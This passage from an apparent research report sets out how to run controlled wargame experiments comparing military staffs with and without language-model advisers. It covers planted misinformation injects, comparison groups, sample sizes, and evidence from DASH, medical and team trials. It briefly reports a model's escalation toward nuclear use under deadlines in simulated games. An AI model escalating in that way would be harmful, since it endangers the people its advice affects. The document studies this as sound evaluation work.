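Time pressure can come from a short deadline or from the workload, the amount a team has to do before that deadline, and the two can affect the team differently. A team with six hours and 400 reports may be under more pressure than a team with one hour and ten reports. Researchers can vary the two separately by changing the time limit but not the reports, or the number of reports but not the time limit.

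Fatigue is separate from time pressure. An officer who has been awake for 20 hours may accept a poor draft even if nothing is due until noon. The experiments in this section lasted between a few minutes and a few hours, so they can't measure this effect. A study could randomly assign teams to play the same game either after a night's sleep or at the end of a night shift.

In a crisis that lasts for days, the officers who read the first reports hand over to replacements who rely on notes. If a model writes those notes, an error from the first night can be accepted without question by the third. Keeping several teams in a building for three days would be expensive, but researchers could study the same problem in an afternoon. They would give a fresh team the record of an invented crisis that is already two days old, with one early mistake in it, and see whether anyone checks the original report.

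A deadline also affects the model, even though the model only reads about it. In Payne's nuclear games, GPT-5.2's typical peak level of escalation rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the games can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the rest of the scenario. Still, an officer who types "we have 20 minutes" may get different advice from one who doesn't, so a study should record which participants tell the model about the deadline.

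### Does pressure make people rely on AI more?

Researchers disagree about how well established it is that time pressure increases reliance on AI and other tools. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of reliance on AI and tests it by giving programmers either one hour or four for the same task. The paper argues that the measure should be higher for the one-hour group because robust evidence shows that people under time pressure rely more on external tools. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings mixed, citing one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it.

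Their own experiment has the advantage of using experts. They asked 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the same people estimated the same images with an AI's prediction. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

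Under the countdown, the experts moved further towards the AI's figure. Reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Rosbach and colleagues counted a change as harmful when an expert who had been on the correct side of 25 per cent tumour cells, a threshold that matters for genetic testing, moved to the wrong side along with the AI. This happened in 19 of 280 assisted estimates (7 per cent) with the countdown, and in the same number without it. The resulting errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19, but 19 cases in each condition are too few to be sure of this difference.

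The 7 per cent is hard to interpret. It is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so experts gave way to the AI more than 7 per cent of the time when it was wrong. But some experts might have changed their minds after two weeks even without the AI, and the study had no second unassisted round to measure this.

Relying more on advice under pressure can also be sensible. Under the countdown, the experts' average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. People have good reason to give advice more weight when pressure makes their own judgement worse but doesn't affect the advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were better at resisting wrong AI advice, but they also rejected more of the right advice. A study of tired or hurried officers therefore needs to include both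 right and wrong advice at each level of pressure.

The kind of time pressure probably matters too. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, not because a clock is counting down. The same is true of staffs. An officer with 40 unread reports can decide which of them to skip, which a model's summary makes easy, whereas a ten-second countdown forces a choice.

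### Where the saved time goes

Officers may use the time that military AI saves to act sooner, although its advocates often say it will free them to think. According to reports cited by Kahn and colleagues, the Maven system got information to senior commanders in the Iran war within minutes, rather than the hours or days it once took. They name it as one reason the United States could attack thousands of targets in a short time. The United States therefore used at least part of the saved time to strike faster.

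People who are given extra time may not do much with it. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people play members of a city council. In the scenario, a company had contaminated the town's water and was offering to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness and wrote an essay to justify accepting or rejecting the offer. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot with access to all the documents was available for the first third of that time, the last third, the whole time or not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to sources and judgements of how trustworthy those sources were, and lost points for errors.

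| Access to the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

People who started with the chatbot gained far less from 20 extra minutes than people who started alone. With the extra time, they added almost no arguments beyond those the chatbot had given them, while people who started alone added about two. People with constant access also remembered less of the documents than those with no chatbot. The comparisons within each time limit are less certain. With 10 minutes, people with early or constant access did significantly better than those with late access, but not significantly better than those with no chatbot. With 30 minutes, essay scores did not differ significantly between any of the four groups.

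If the result carries over to staffs, it supports letting officers form a first view before they open the model's draft, provided they have time. When they have very little time, doing so could leave them with a worse plan. But Zhi and colleagues fixed how long everyone worked, so their experiment can show what people do with extra time but not whether a staff that finishes early would keep working or send out the order.

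To find that out, researchers have to let teams decide before the deadline and record both when the team first has a complete plan and when the commander issues the order. Suppose unassisted teams have a plan at 03:40 and issue the order at 04:10, while assisted teams have a plan at 02:40. If the assisted teams issue their order at 03:10, they have used the saved hour to act sooner. If they also issue it at 04:10, they have used the hour for something else, and researchers need logs that show what. Officers may have opened original reports, worked out another option or argued about the boats. They may equally have polished the slides, or the commander may have asked for two more briefings because briefings now took less work to prepare.

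Deciding faster is sometimes right. An early order gives an escort time to get into position, but it also means deciding without the reports that come in later. A game can test whether deciding faster is right only if waiting has both advantages and disadvantages.

### A six-hour game with planted errors

In the convoy crisis, for example, the game runs from midnight to 06:00 with the five-person team described earlier. The convoy is due to enter the strait at dawn, when the game ends. The commander must issue the order by 05:30, but may issue it earlier and change it later. A closer escort needs 45 minutes to move up, so the commander can't choose that option after 05:15. The teams don't know that the fast boats are taking part in a coastguard rescue exercise.

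| Time | What happens | Who learns of it, and how | Reliability | Difference between assisted and unassisted teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | Orders, ship positions and 40 reports, most of them irrelevant | Orders to the commander, the rest in a shared folder | True | The model also has the shared folder |
| 02:00 | Fast boats leave the harbour | Intelligence officer, by radio | True, but nothing about weapons | None |
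| 02:20 | A digest of the 40 reports leaves out a notice of the rescue exercise | Everyone, in the shared folder | Incomplete | The digest comes from the model or from a human watch officer |
| 03:10 | A message in a merchant ship's name says that the boats are laying mines | Operations officer, by email | False, sent by the other side | The model also receives the email |
| 03:50 | The network fails for 40 minutes | Everyone | – | Both lose email and the folder; assisted teams also lose the model |
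| 04:10 | One ship has contaminated fuel, so the convoy can wait only until 08:00, not 11:00 | Logistics officer, by telephone | True | The model has this only if someone types it in |
| 04:45 | Drone pictures show the boats in a line with their lights on and no mines on deck | Intelligence officer, as images | True, but open to interpretation | None |
| 05:30 | The order is due | Commander | – | None |

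The last half hour is for asking each officer separately what they believed about the boats, and why.

Exercise planners already have a form for this, the *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form*, published on the Massachusetts state website. It has spaces for the channel, the person who delivers the inject, the player who receives it, the action that the organisers expect, and the expected and actual times. In an experiment, recording the actual time is essential. If the false email reaches the assisted teams ten minutes later than the others because an organiser was busy, the delay could look like an effect of the model.

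Both the assisted and the unassisted teams get a digest with the same wording and the same omission. An organiser playing the watch officer gives the unassisted teams theirs. If only the assisted teams got a faulty digest, they would probably do worse, and the result would show only that missing information is harmful. The notice missing from the digest stays in the folder, so any team can find it by reading the original reports. Teams can also ask their model or watch officer whether anything else is planned for that night, and both are free to look.

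The researchers have to prepare this one summary in advance because a live model won't reliably leave out the right line. Ideally, they would run the pinned model on the folder many times beforehand and use an omission it actually made. The inject then measures how well teams recover from a gap, not how often gaps occur. An unassisted staff that wrote its own digest might have included the notice. To find out how often the model and officers each leave out something important, the researchers would need a separate count of omissions in unscripted summaries by both.

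Both kinds of team receive the false report in an identically worded email, but it can do more damage in teams assisted by a model, because the email is also added to the model's documents. An intelligence officer who asks the model what the boats are doing may read that they are probably laying mines, and take this as confirmation when the answer is based on the same email. The researchers should check whether officers later attribute the report of mines to one source or two.

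A team that issues its order at 03:30 acts on the false report, while a team that waits for the drone pictures still has half an hour to choose the closer escort. If this were the only version of the game, waiting would always look like good judgment. There should be a second version in which the mine report is true and the options for dealing with mines run out before the pictures arrive. Teams that wait out of habit would then do well in one version and badly in the other.

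The network failure affects both assisted and unassisted teams, because a fault that removed only the model would not disrupt the unassisted teams. The assisted teams lose more, which is fair because a real headquarters that depends on a model would also lose more. The telephone call about fuel comes during the failure, so when the network returns at 04:30, the logistics officer knows that the convoy must move by 08:00, but the model still has the old deadline of 11:00. If an officer then asks the model to update the plan, the researchers can see whether anyone corrects the deadline first.

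Price's trial also suggests that the model should receive each inject only when the team does and should never have access to the schedule. Otherwise, an officer who asks what the boats will do next might get the answer from the organisers' file.

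## Comparing assisted teams with unassisted ones

Suppose a staff with a model adviser handles the convoy crisis well. It finds the notice about the rescue exercise, orders the closer escort in time and brings the ships through safely. To credit the model with any of this, researchers need to know the counterfactual, or what the same staff would have done on the same night without the model. Nobody can observe that, because officers who have finished the game know what the boats were doing and can't play it again as if for the first time.

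Researchers therefore use unassisted staffs to estimate roughly what assisted staffs would have done without the model. Comparing one staff of each kind is not enough, because two staffs with identical tools would also make different decisions. If researchers randomly assign many staffs to work with or without the model, differences in talent and experience even out on average.

### What "without the model" means

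A headquarters that doesn't buy a language model still has search tools and spreadsheets, and it might spend the money on another officer. Researchers can compare an assisted team with a team using only those tools, a team with an extra officer, or the model working alone.

| Assisted team compared with | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| A team with its usual tools | Does adding the model change the staff's decisions or improve them? |
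| A team with ordinary software for the same job, such as keyword search and order templates | Does the staff need a language model, or would simpler software do? |
| A team with an extra officer | Does the model help more than another person would? |
| The model alone | Does the staff improve on the model's plan or make it worse? |

The Bundeswehr experiment made the comparison with ordinary software by giving its control group a keyword search in the same interface.

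A medical trial shows why it helps to test the model alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual resources, and the rest had only the usual resources. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

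Given that last figure, the doctors probably had a good adviser but got little out of it. Without that figure, GPT-4 would look useless. The comparison favours GPT-4 somewhat, because the researchers had refined its prompt, while the doctors had to write their own. Clinicians had also already summarised the relevant facts of each case, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

A later trial with 70 clinicians, *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a more structured procedure. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, then the AI summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave theirs first, compared with 75 per cent for clinicians using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, which was not significantly different from either collaborative score. A disappointing result for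 assisted staffs could therefore come from the way they work with the model, and researchers would need to test more than one procedure to find out whether it does.

Testing the model alone in the convoy crisis would take no officers' time, and researchers could do it hundreds of times. But the model would learn of the engineer's telephone call about the contaminated fuel only if an organiser typed it in, and the organiser would then be helping the model by picking out a call that matters. Researchers could run versions with and without the call and report the results separately.

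*Bringing Everyone to the Table* is a good precedent for comparing a model with an extra person. In it, Microsoft researchers divided facts about three invented cities among the members of 281 online groups of five, then asked each group to choose one city to host a sporting event. Each group got no help, a written reminder to share what they knew, a sixth person as facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. Neither kind of facilitator was given any facts about the cities.

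Groups with GPT-4o brought up about three more of the 30 facts than groups with no help, and about two and a half more than groups with a human facilitator. GPT-4o was much more likely than the human facilitators to address people by name and ask for their information. But 23 per cent of its groups chose the best city, compared with 31 per cent of groups with no help and 30 per cent of groups with a human facilitator, though chance could explain these differences in choices. If the GPT-4o groups had added up the pros and cons they mentioned, 63 per cent would have chosen correctly, so they mostly failed to use information they already had.

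In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, by contrast, groups with a model chose better. That model argued against an emerging consensus, which may be what the GPT-4o groups needed. Neither experiment compared a model with a trained staff officer. The human facilitators in the Microsoft experiment were online recruits with a few lines of instructions.

### A brigade with no comparison

Military reports of faster planning often come from a single unit. In April 2026, the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI tools at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where Army units train against a resident opposing force. Three of the brigade's staff officers described the exercise for the Modern War Institute. The staff produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each, which the officers say is faster than most brigade staffs manage there. For one order,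 the plans officer talked through the plan at a map for 20 minutes while an AI tool transcribed the talk. Another AI tool turned the transcript into a draft order within half an hour.

The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told reporters that the battalions finished their orders 72 hours early, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). He said this left them time to rehearse and add obstacles, and that their defence held.

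All this may be due to the tools, but nobody knows how fast the same staff would have been without them. The staff had spent a year building AI into its planning, and that much attention to planning should make a staff faster even without the tools. The comparison with "most brigade staffs" is the officers' impression, unsupported by figures. Since other brigades train at the same centre, the Army could log when each staff issues its orders. That would be better evidence than an impression, though brigades that adopt AI early may be unusually good ones.

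The officers also found errors in the AI's drafts, including wrong unit designations, invented names for control measures, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. They credit their section chiefs with catching these. The list leaves out any errors the section chiefs missed, and tired officers who write an order by hand also make mistakes. To learn whether the tools made the orders more or less accurate, researchers would have to check the final orders of assisted and unassisted brigades against the same source documents.

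The brigade chose not to use AI to develop courses of action. Bell said language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", while the staff officers argue that this work belongs to the commander and staff regardless of what the software can do. The exercise therefore provides evidence about using AI to draft and sort documents, but little about what happens when a model recommends a plan.

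### Nine turns at the staff college

The US Army Command and General Staff College included unassisted teams for comparison in a wargame on 12 November 2025. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes two groups of 16 officers who used an AI agent to test their plans for a war in the Pacific and completed nine full turns in under three hours. Parallel teams that used traditional methods completed at most two turns, and many completed only one.

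The article says that throughput rose by a factor of five. But nine turns appears to be the total for both groups, which would mean four or five turns per group. If so, the AI-enabled groups were about 2 to 4.5 times as fast as the others. The article also counts hundreds of simulated repetitions within each turn and concludes that nine turns became 900. Those repetitions show how results vary under one set of assumptions, so they can't replace turns in which officers try something new.

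More importantly, the AI was mainly the adjudicator. It calculated losses, moved units and wrote up the results, which people normally do by hand. The game therefore shows that a model can speed up adjudication, but not whether officers make better plans when a model advises them.

Extra turns help only if their results are believable. When the model underestimated the enemy's missile salvos, the officers had to make the enemy more lethal. *Accelerating Decision-Making*, a Small Wars Journal article by an instructor and two students, reports that detailed prompts consistently skewed the results towards friendly forces in another game at the college, which had no unassisted team. When the staff there doubted one optimistic result, the model's explanation was strong air and artillery support. The staff reran the turn with weaker support and friendly losses rose, which the article treats as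 proof that the model's logic was sound. The rerun shows that the model was consistent, but it could still have been wrong about how well the artillery works.

The most interesting claim about quality from the November game is that the AI-enabled groups identified 40 per cent more risks and branches (possible changes of plan). The article doesn't explain who counted them or how. Groups that play more turns have more chances to find problems, and the model suggested some of the problems. In the sixth turn, for example, it pointed out a fuel shortage that the supply officers had missed, and a team that stopped after two turns would not have reached that point in the game.

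Senior observers thought the AI-enabled teams' final plans were as good as those of experienced headquarters, but the article gives no such rating for the other teams. The people who ran and played the game also wrote the article. The college could have learned much more by having outside officers grade every team's final plan with the names removed.

### The Air Force experiments

The Air Force has come closest to comparing teams assisted by language models with unassisted ones, in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Over two weeks in Las Vegas, software teams build AI tools for one part of battle management, and military crews try them in simulated combat. It is unclear from the published accounts which tools were language models.

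At the first event, in spring 2025, a mixed American and Canadian staff played one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the staff made decisions seven times as fast and found three times as many valid solutions with AI. As in the NATO-affiliated game in Slovenia, practice could explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain all of a sevenfold increase in speed.

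DASH 2, in July 2025, had a better design. Crews with AI competed against crews without it at choosing weapons for targets, and the organisers measured speed, quantity and quality, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. But nearly all the published results describe what the software produced, and the officials' figures vary widely. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said the software took eight seconds and the operators 16 minutes, which would make it 120 times as fast. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series, put the speed-up at 16-fold. They may have been describing different tools or different parts of the task.

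Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No crew can read 300 options in a few minutes, so the quality of the one it picks matters far more than the number available. One company's recommendations were valid only about 70 per cent of the time, although a single fix would have raised this above 90 per cent. Claude's example of a bad option was a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a cloudy day, which an experienced crew would probably reject. Comparing assisted and unassisted crews could show whether they reject such options under pressure, but the Air Force has not released that result.

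Developers also often sat beside the operators during test runs and used the operators' comments to improve the software. This is a sensible way to develop a tool, but crews in different sessions therefore got advice from different versions of the software.

### Why 97 per cent against 48 is not a result about teams

*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official Air Force account of DASH 3 in September 2025, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 per cent of which were viable and tactically valid. The AI systems took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable.

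These figures compare software working alone with people working alone, so they don't show that AI doubles the quality of a crew's plans. A crew using the best tool might score above 97 per cent by catching its few bad plans, or below it by making good ones worse. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. This suggests that operators wanted to change them, but there are no figures on whether their changes helped.

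The comparison between software and people is also uneven, because the 97 per cent is the best score among seven software teams, while the 48 per cent describes human performance in general. Picking the top scorer exaggerates its quality. If seven equally good tools each wrote 30 plans, and each plan had an 80 per cent chance of being viable, the top score would average about 90 per cent through luck alone. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the gap in DASH 3, but a fair test would choose the best tool in one round and measure it in another.

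In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund explains that the organisers deliberately gave operators problems outside their normal training, involving ships, space and electronic warfare, and an hour to solve them. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of material beforehand, including tables of weapon performance, but people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. The data were unclassified approximations of what the operators normally use.

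The company with the best tool had converted the spreadsheets and written instructions into a form its software could read, but the operators had no comparable help. A crew with a well-designed reference sheet might have done much better than 48 per cent, so a comparison with ordinary software would have been useful.

DASH 3 still provides evidence that well-prepared software can beat stressed people at unfamiliar problems with many numbers to remember, which a crisis staff will often face. But writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

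Later events have not filled the gap. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* reports that the Air Force linked three tools into one workflow in May 2026. A captain said that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that with the tool they could complete five or six. This is one officer's before-and-after comparison, and the Air Force was still analysing its data. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, mentions data on operators' workload from the next event but no comparison of performance.

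The Air Force could fix this without redesigning the series. For the last two days of an event, the organisers could freeze the software, draw lots to decide which crews use it, and have judges score the plan each crew finally chooses without knowing who wrote it.

### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

Much more evidence comes from civilian work. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They express each result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. On average, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

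These results are consistent. If people score 60 on a task, the AI scores 80 and people with the AI score 75, the AI has helped the people, but together they still do worse than the AI alone. People gained most from AI when it was better than they were, which happened more often in decision tasks than in creative ones.

The comparison with the better of the two is less certain. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI alone, and removing outliers shrinks the deficit from 0.35 to 0.20. The method is also slightly biased against the combination, because when two scores are close, the higher one is often partly due to luck. The gain over people alone may be overstated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers publish only their successes.

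Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages can't predict what would happen in a particular headquarters. Two patterns are encouraging for staffs. Combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, as a staff normally would, and online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these patterns may reflect other differences between the experiments.

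Training may matter too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the 74 studies in an earlier review by the same team, which found a similar shortfall against the better of the human or the AI alone. Most of those studies gave participants no feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The human–AI combination tended to beat the better of the two when participants got feedback as well as explanations from the AI, but tended to do worse when they got explanations without feedback. This evidence is tentative, but it is a good reason to show officers the right answers during practice.

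### Trials with whole teams

Most of this research is about individuals, and gains may shrink in teams. In *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams*, Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong (2024) randomly assigned 435 people to 122 teams of three to five. Some teams had no AI, some shared one ChatGPT account and some had an account for each member. Every team wrote a series of articles on careers for students and a digital strategy for a chain of shops. Six raters, who did not know which teams had used AI, scored each piece of work from one to ten.

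Quality averaged 5.59 for teams without AI, 5.99 for teams with one AI account and 5.97 for teams in which everyone had an account. AI explained between 2 and 4 per cent of the variation in scores, while Li and colleagues cite studies of individuals in which it explained 20 to 60 per cent. AI did not significantly reduce the time teams took. Teams with several accounts were more likely to do very well or very badly. An armed force might care more about this spread than about the average, because one disastrous plan can outweigh the benefit of several slightly better ones.

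Military researchers could copy two features of this trial. The raters did not know which condition each team was in, and the teams without AI got to use ChatGPT after handing in their work, so that they would be less likely to resent missing out. Officers may also stop trying if they discover that another team has a model.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* shows how to separate the effect of a model from that of an extra colleague. In the experiment, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems, alone or in pairs and with or without AI. Individuals with AI produced work as good as that of pairs without it. A military version could compare teams of five and six, each with and without a model, to test whether the model can replace the sixth officer. The result may be different, because an officer who checks fuel figures overnight does a very different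 job from a colleague who helps invent products for a day.

Some trials can also measure results in the real world. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment by Ju and Aral in which people designed advertisements, each paired with either another person or an AI. When the advertisements ran, those from the two kinds of pair attracted similar numbers of clicks. A crisis study can't measure real-world results in this way, so it depends much more on its judges.

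Wargames can also be run as large experiments. *International Crisis Stability War Game* (Schneider) describes a game in which 580 players from government, the armed forces, industry and universities formed 115 teams of three to five. The organisers varied what the teams knew about cyber weaknesses in the control of nuclear weapons. The published analysis, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), calls the game quasi-experimental. The game had only two moves and no adjudication, which made it far easier to repeat than a six-hour staff exercise.

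### How many teams a study needs

The number of teams depends mainly on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Let d be the difference between the average scores of assisted and unassisted teams, in standard deviations. If unassisted teams average 60 points and the standard deviation is 10, then d = 0.5 means that assisted teams average 65. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, which is an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true effect is that large. The number of teams needed in each group is then approximately:

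n = 16/d²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. The 2 is there because both averages are uncertain, 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives 80 per cent power.

| Difference to detect (d) | Teams per group | People in both groups, in teams of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 640 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 178 | 1,780 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 4,000 |

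The formula counts teams, not officers, because the members of a team reach one decision together.

A study would need 100 teams per group to detect a quality gain like the one in the trial by Li and colleagues, which works out at about 0.4. Sixty-four might be enough if the gain were 0.53, the average that Vaccaro and colleagues found. Each extra comparison, such as a team with a sixth officer, adds another group of the same size, though testing the model alone requires no officers.

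By the same arithmetic, Schneider's wargame, with about 29 teams in each of its four conditions, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.74 standard deviations or more between any two conditions. A staff college that compares ten assisted teams with ten unassisted ones can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 or more, which is larger than most useful tools produce. If it finds no significant difference, the model could still have helped or harmed the teams considerably.

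Yes-or-no outcomes need even more teams, especially when they are rare. Suppose 10 per cent of unassisted teams fire on the boats, and the model raises this to 20 per cent. That increase would matter to any armed force, but detecting it with 80 per cent power takes about 200 teams per group, or 2,000 people in all. In a study with 64 teams per group, about six unassisted teams and 13 assisted ones would fire on average, and the difference would be statistically significant only about a third of the time. Even the Microsoft experiment, with 70 groups per condition, could reliably detect a change in the rate of correct choices only if it rose from 31 per cent to about 54 or fell to about 12.

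### Letting each team play twice

A study needs far fewer teams if each one plays once with the model and once without it, because comparing each team with itself largely cancels out differences in talent between teams. If r is the correlation between a team's two scores, the study needs about 16(1 − r)/d² teams in total. With r = 0.5 and d = 0.5, that is 32 teams, or 160 people instead of the 640 needed when each team plays only once. If doing well in one game only weakly predicts doing well in the other, so that r is 0.2, the study needs about 51 teams for the same d.

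Each team should play one game with the model and one without. The two games need different crises, since teams would remember the first. Half the teams should use the model in their first game and half in their second, and within each half, each crisis should come first equally often. With 32 teams, this gives four groups of eight. Balancing the order means that practice helps assisted and unassisted games equally, which the first DASH event could not ensure.

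Balancing doesn't remove carry-over, which happens when using the model in the first game changes how a team works in the second. A team might learn from the model to ask what else is scheduled for that night, and keep asking without it. Suppose the model adds five points, and teams that use it first keep two of those points when they play without it. Those teams show a gain of only three points, while the others show five. The average gain is then four, which understates the model's benefit. If teams instead come to rely on the model and struggle without it, the study overstates the benefit.

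Researchers could check for carry-over by looking only at the first games, which it can't affect. But 32 teams provide only 16 per group for that comparison, enough to detect only differences of one standard deviation or more. The design that needs the fewest teams is therefore too small to show whether carry-over has biased its results. A gap of several weeks between games might reduce carry-over, but it won't make officers forget a useful habit.

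A compromise is to have every team play its first game without the model, then give the model to a random half of the teams for the second. The first game measures each team's ability, and nobody has used the model before the comparison begins.

| Design, for d = 0.5 and r = 0.5 | Teams | People | Games | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each team plays once, with or without the model | 128 | 640 | 128 | Needs the most people |
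| Every team plays unassisted, then half get the model | 96 | 480 | 192 | Needs the most games |
| Each team plays once with and once without the model | 32 | 160 | 64 | Carry-over can distort the result |

An armed force that can spare only 160 officers will probably have to accept the risk of carry-over. A study meant to guide a major purchase should use one of the larger designs.

Researchers often ignore how people change as they use an algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. They also show mathematically that switching help on and off from one decision to the next can bias a trial's results if people gradually come to follow the algorithm too readily, start ignoring its alerts,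 or learn when it is right.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving some people the algorithm throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. Researchers can then measure two further effects. The habituation effect is the difference between people who have had the algorithm all along and people who are getting it for the first time. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the algorithm and people who never had it. The method is for algorithms that recommend a single action, but Wang and Baiocchi think the same ideas apply to language models. Using this design with a staff would require a series of games over weeks or months.

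The skilling effect also complicates the choice of unassisted teams. With more than a million users on GenAI.mil, many officers already work with a language model every day. If researchers take it away for a game, they learn how staffs cope when the network fails or a vendor withdraws its model. But the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of adopting a model, because these officers may have stopped practising the work the model does for them. Researchers should at least record how often each player uses such models and spread regular users evenly between the groups.

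## Measuring decision quality and escalation

A study that compares assisted teams with unassisted ones needs a way to tell which teams decided better. Graders in the medical trials could compare a doctor's answer with the correct diagnosis, but crisis decisions have no equivalent standard. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested seven models on 400 scenarios. They measured the models' preferences instead of their accuracy, acknowledging that such questions often have no objectively correct answer.

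Suppose the commander sends the convoy through the strait with a closer escort and nothing happens. The escort may have deterred an attack, the boats may never have planned one, or a mine may have failed to explode. Nobody can replay the night without the escort to see whether it made a difference. Even with a complete record, people could disagree about whether the decision succeeded, because the commander wants to protect the crews, deliver the supplies and avoid a war, and the best plan for one of these aims may be the worst for another. Pozniak and Sania therefore call defining success in foreign policy partly a political act.

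An adversary's aims can stay unclear for decades. When Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, President Kennedy and others at first suspected he wanted a bargaining chip over Berlin. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, reports that this explanation has almost disappeared. Morgan thinks Khrushchev mainly wanted to defend Cuba and narrow the American lead in missiles, but treats even this ranking of motives as provisional.

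### Process, decision and outcome

Researchers can still grade a team if they distinguish three kinds of quality. Process quality is how well the team worked, for example whether it looked for missing information and listened to objections. Decision quality is how good the team's order was, given what the team knew or could have found out in time. Outcome quality is how good the results were.

The Cuban missile crisis shows that a good outcome may not reflect good decisions. Kennedy's advisers debated in secret for almost a week. Their options included bombing the missile sites, invading Cuba and privately giving Khrushchev an ultimatum, according to Prologue Magazine, a publication of the US National Archives. Kennedy chose a naval quarantine, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. Early accounts, mostly by Kennedy's associates, credited brilliant crisis management. Morgan writes that historians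 now tend to see a near-catastrophe, marked by misconceptions and miscalculation, that ended in a lucky draw.

During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons, which American participants learned about only decades later. According to Armed Forces Journal, the Soviet commander had authority to use them if American troops landed. A committee could have studied all the available evidence, chosen an invasion that looked defensible, and started a nuclear war. The real committee got a good outcome, but luck contributed so much that the outcome is weak evidence of good advice.

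Across many crises, better decision processes seem to go with better outcomes. *Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987) tested this by checking presidential decisions in 19 crises for seven symptoms of defective decision-making. *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) studied 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, whose outcomes were rated by 21 foreign policy experts. The decision-making group's structure and its handling of information were significantly related to the outcomes, while features of the situation mattered very little.

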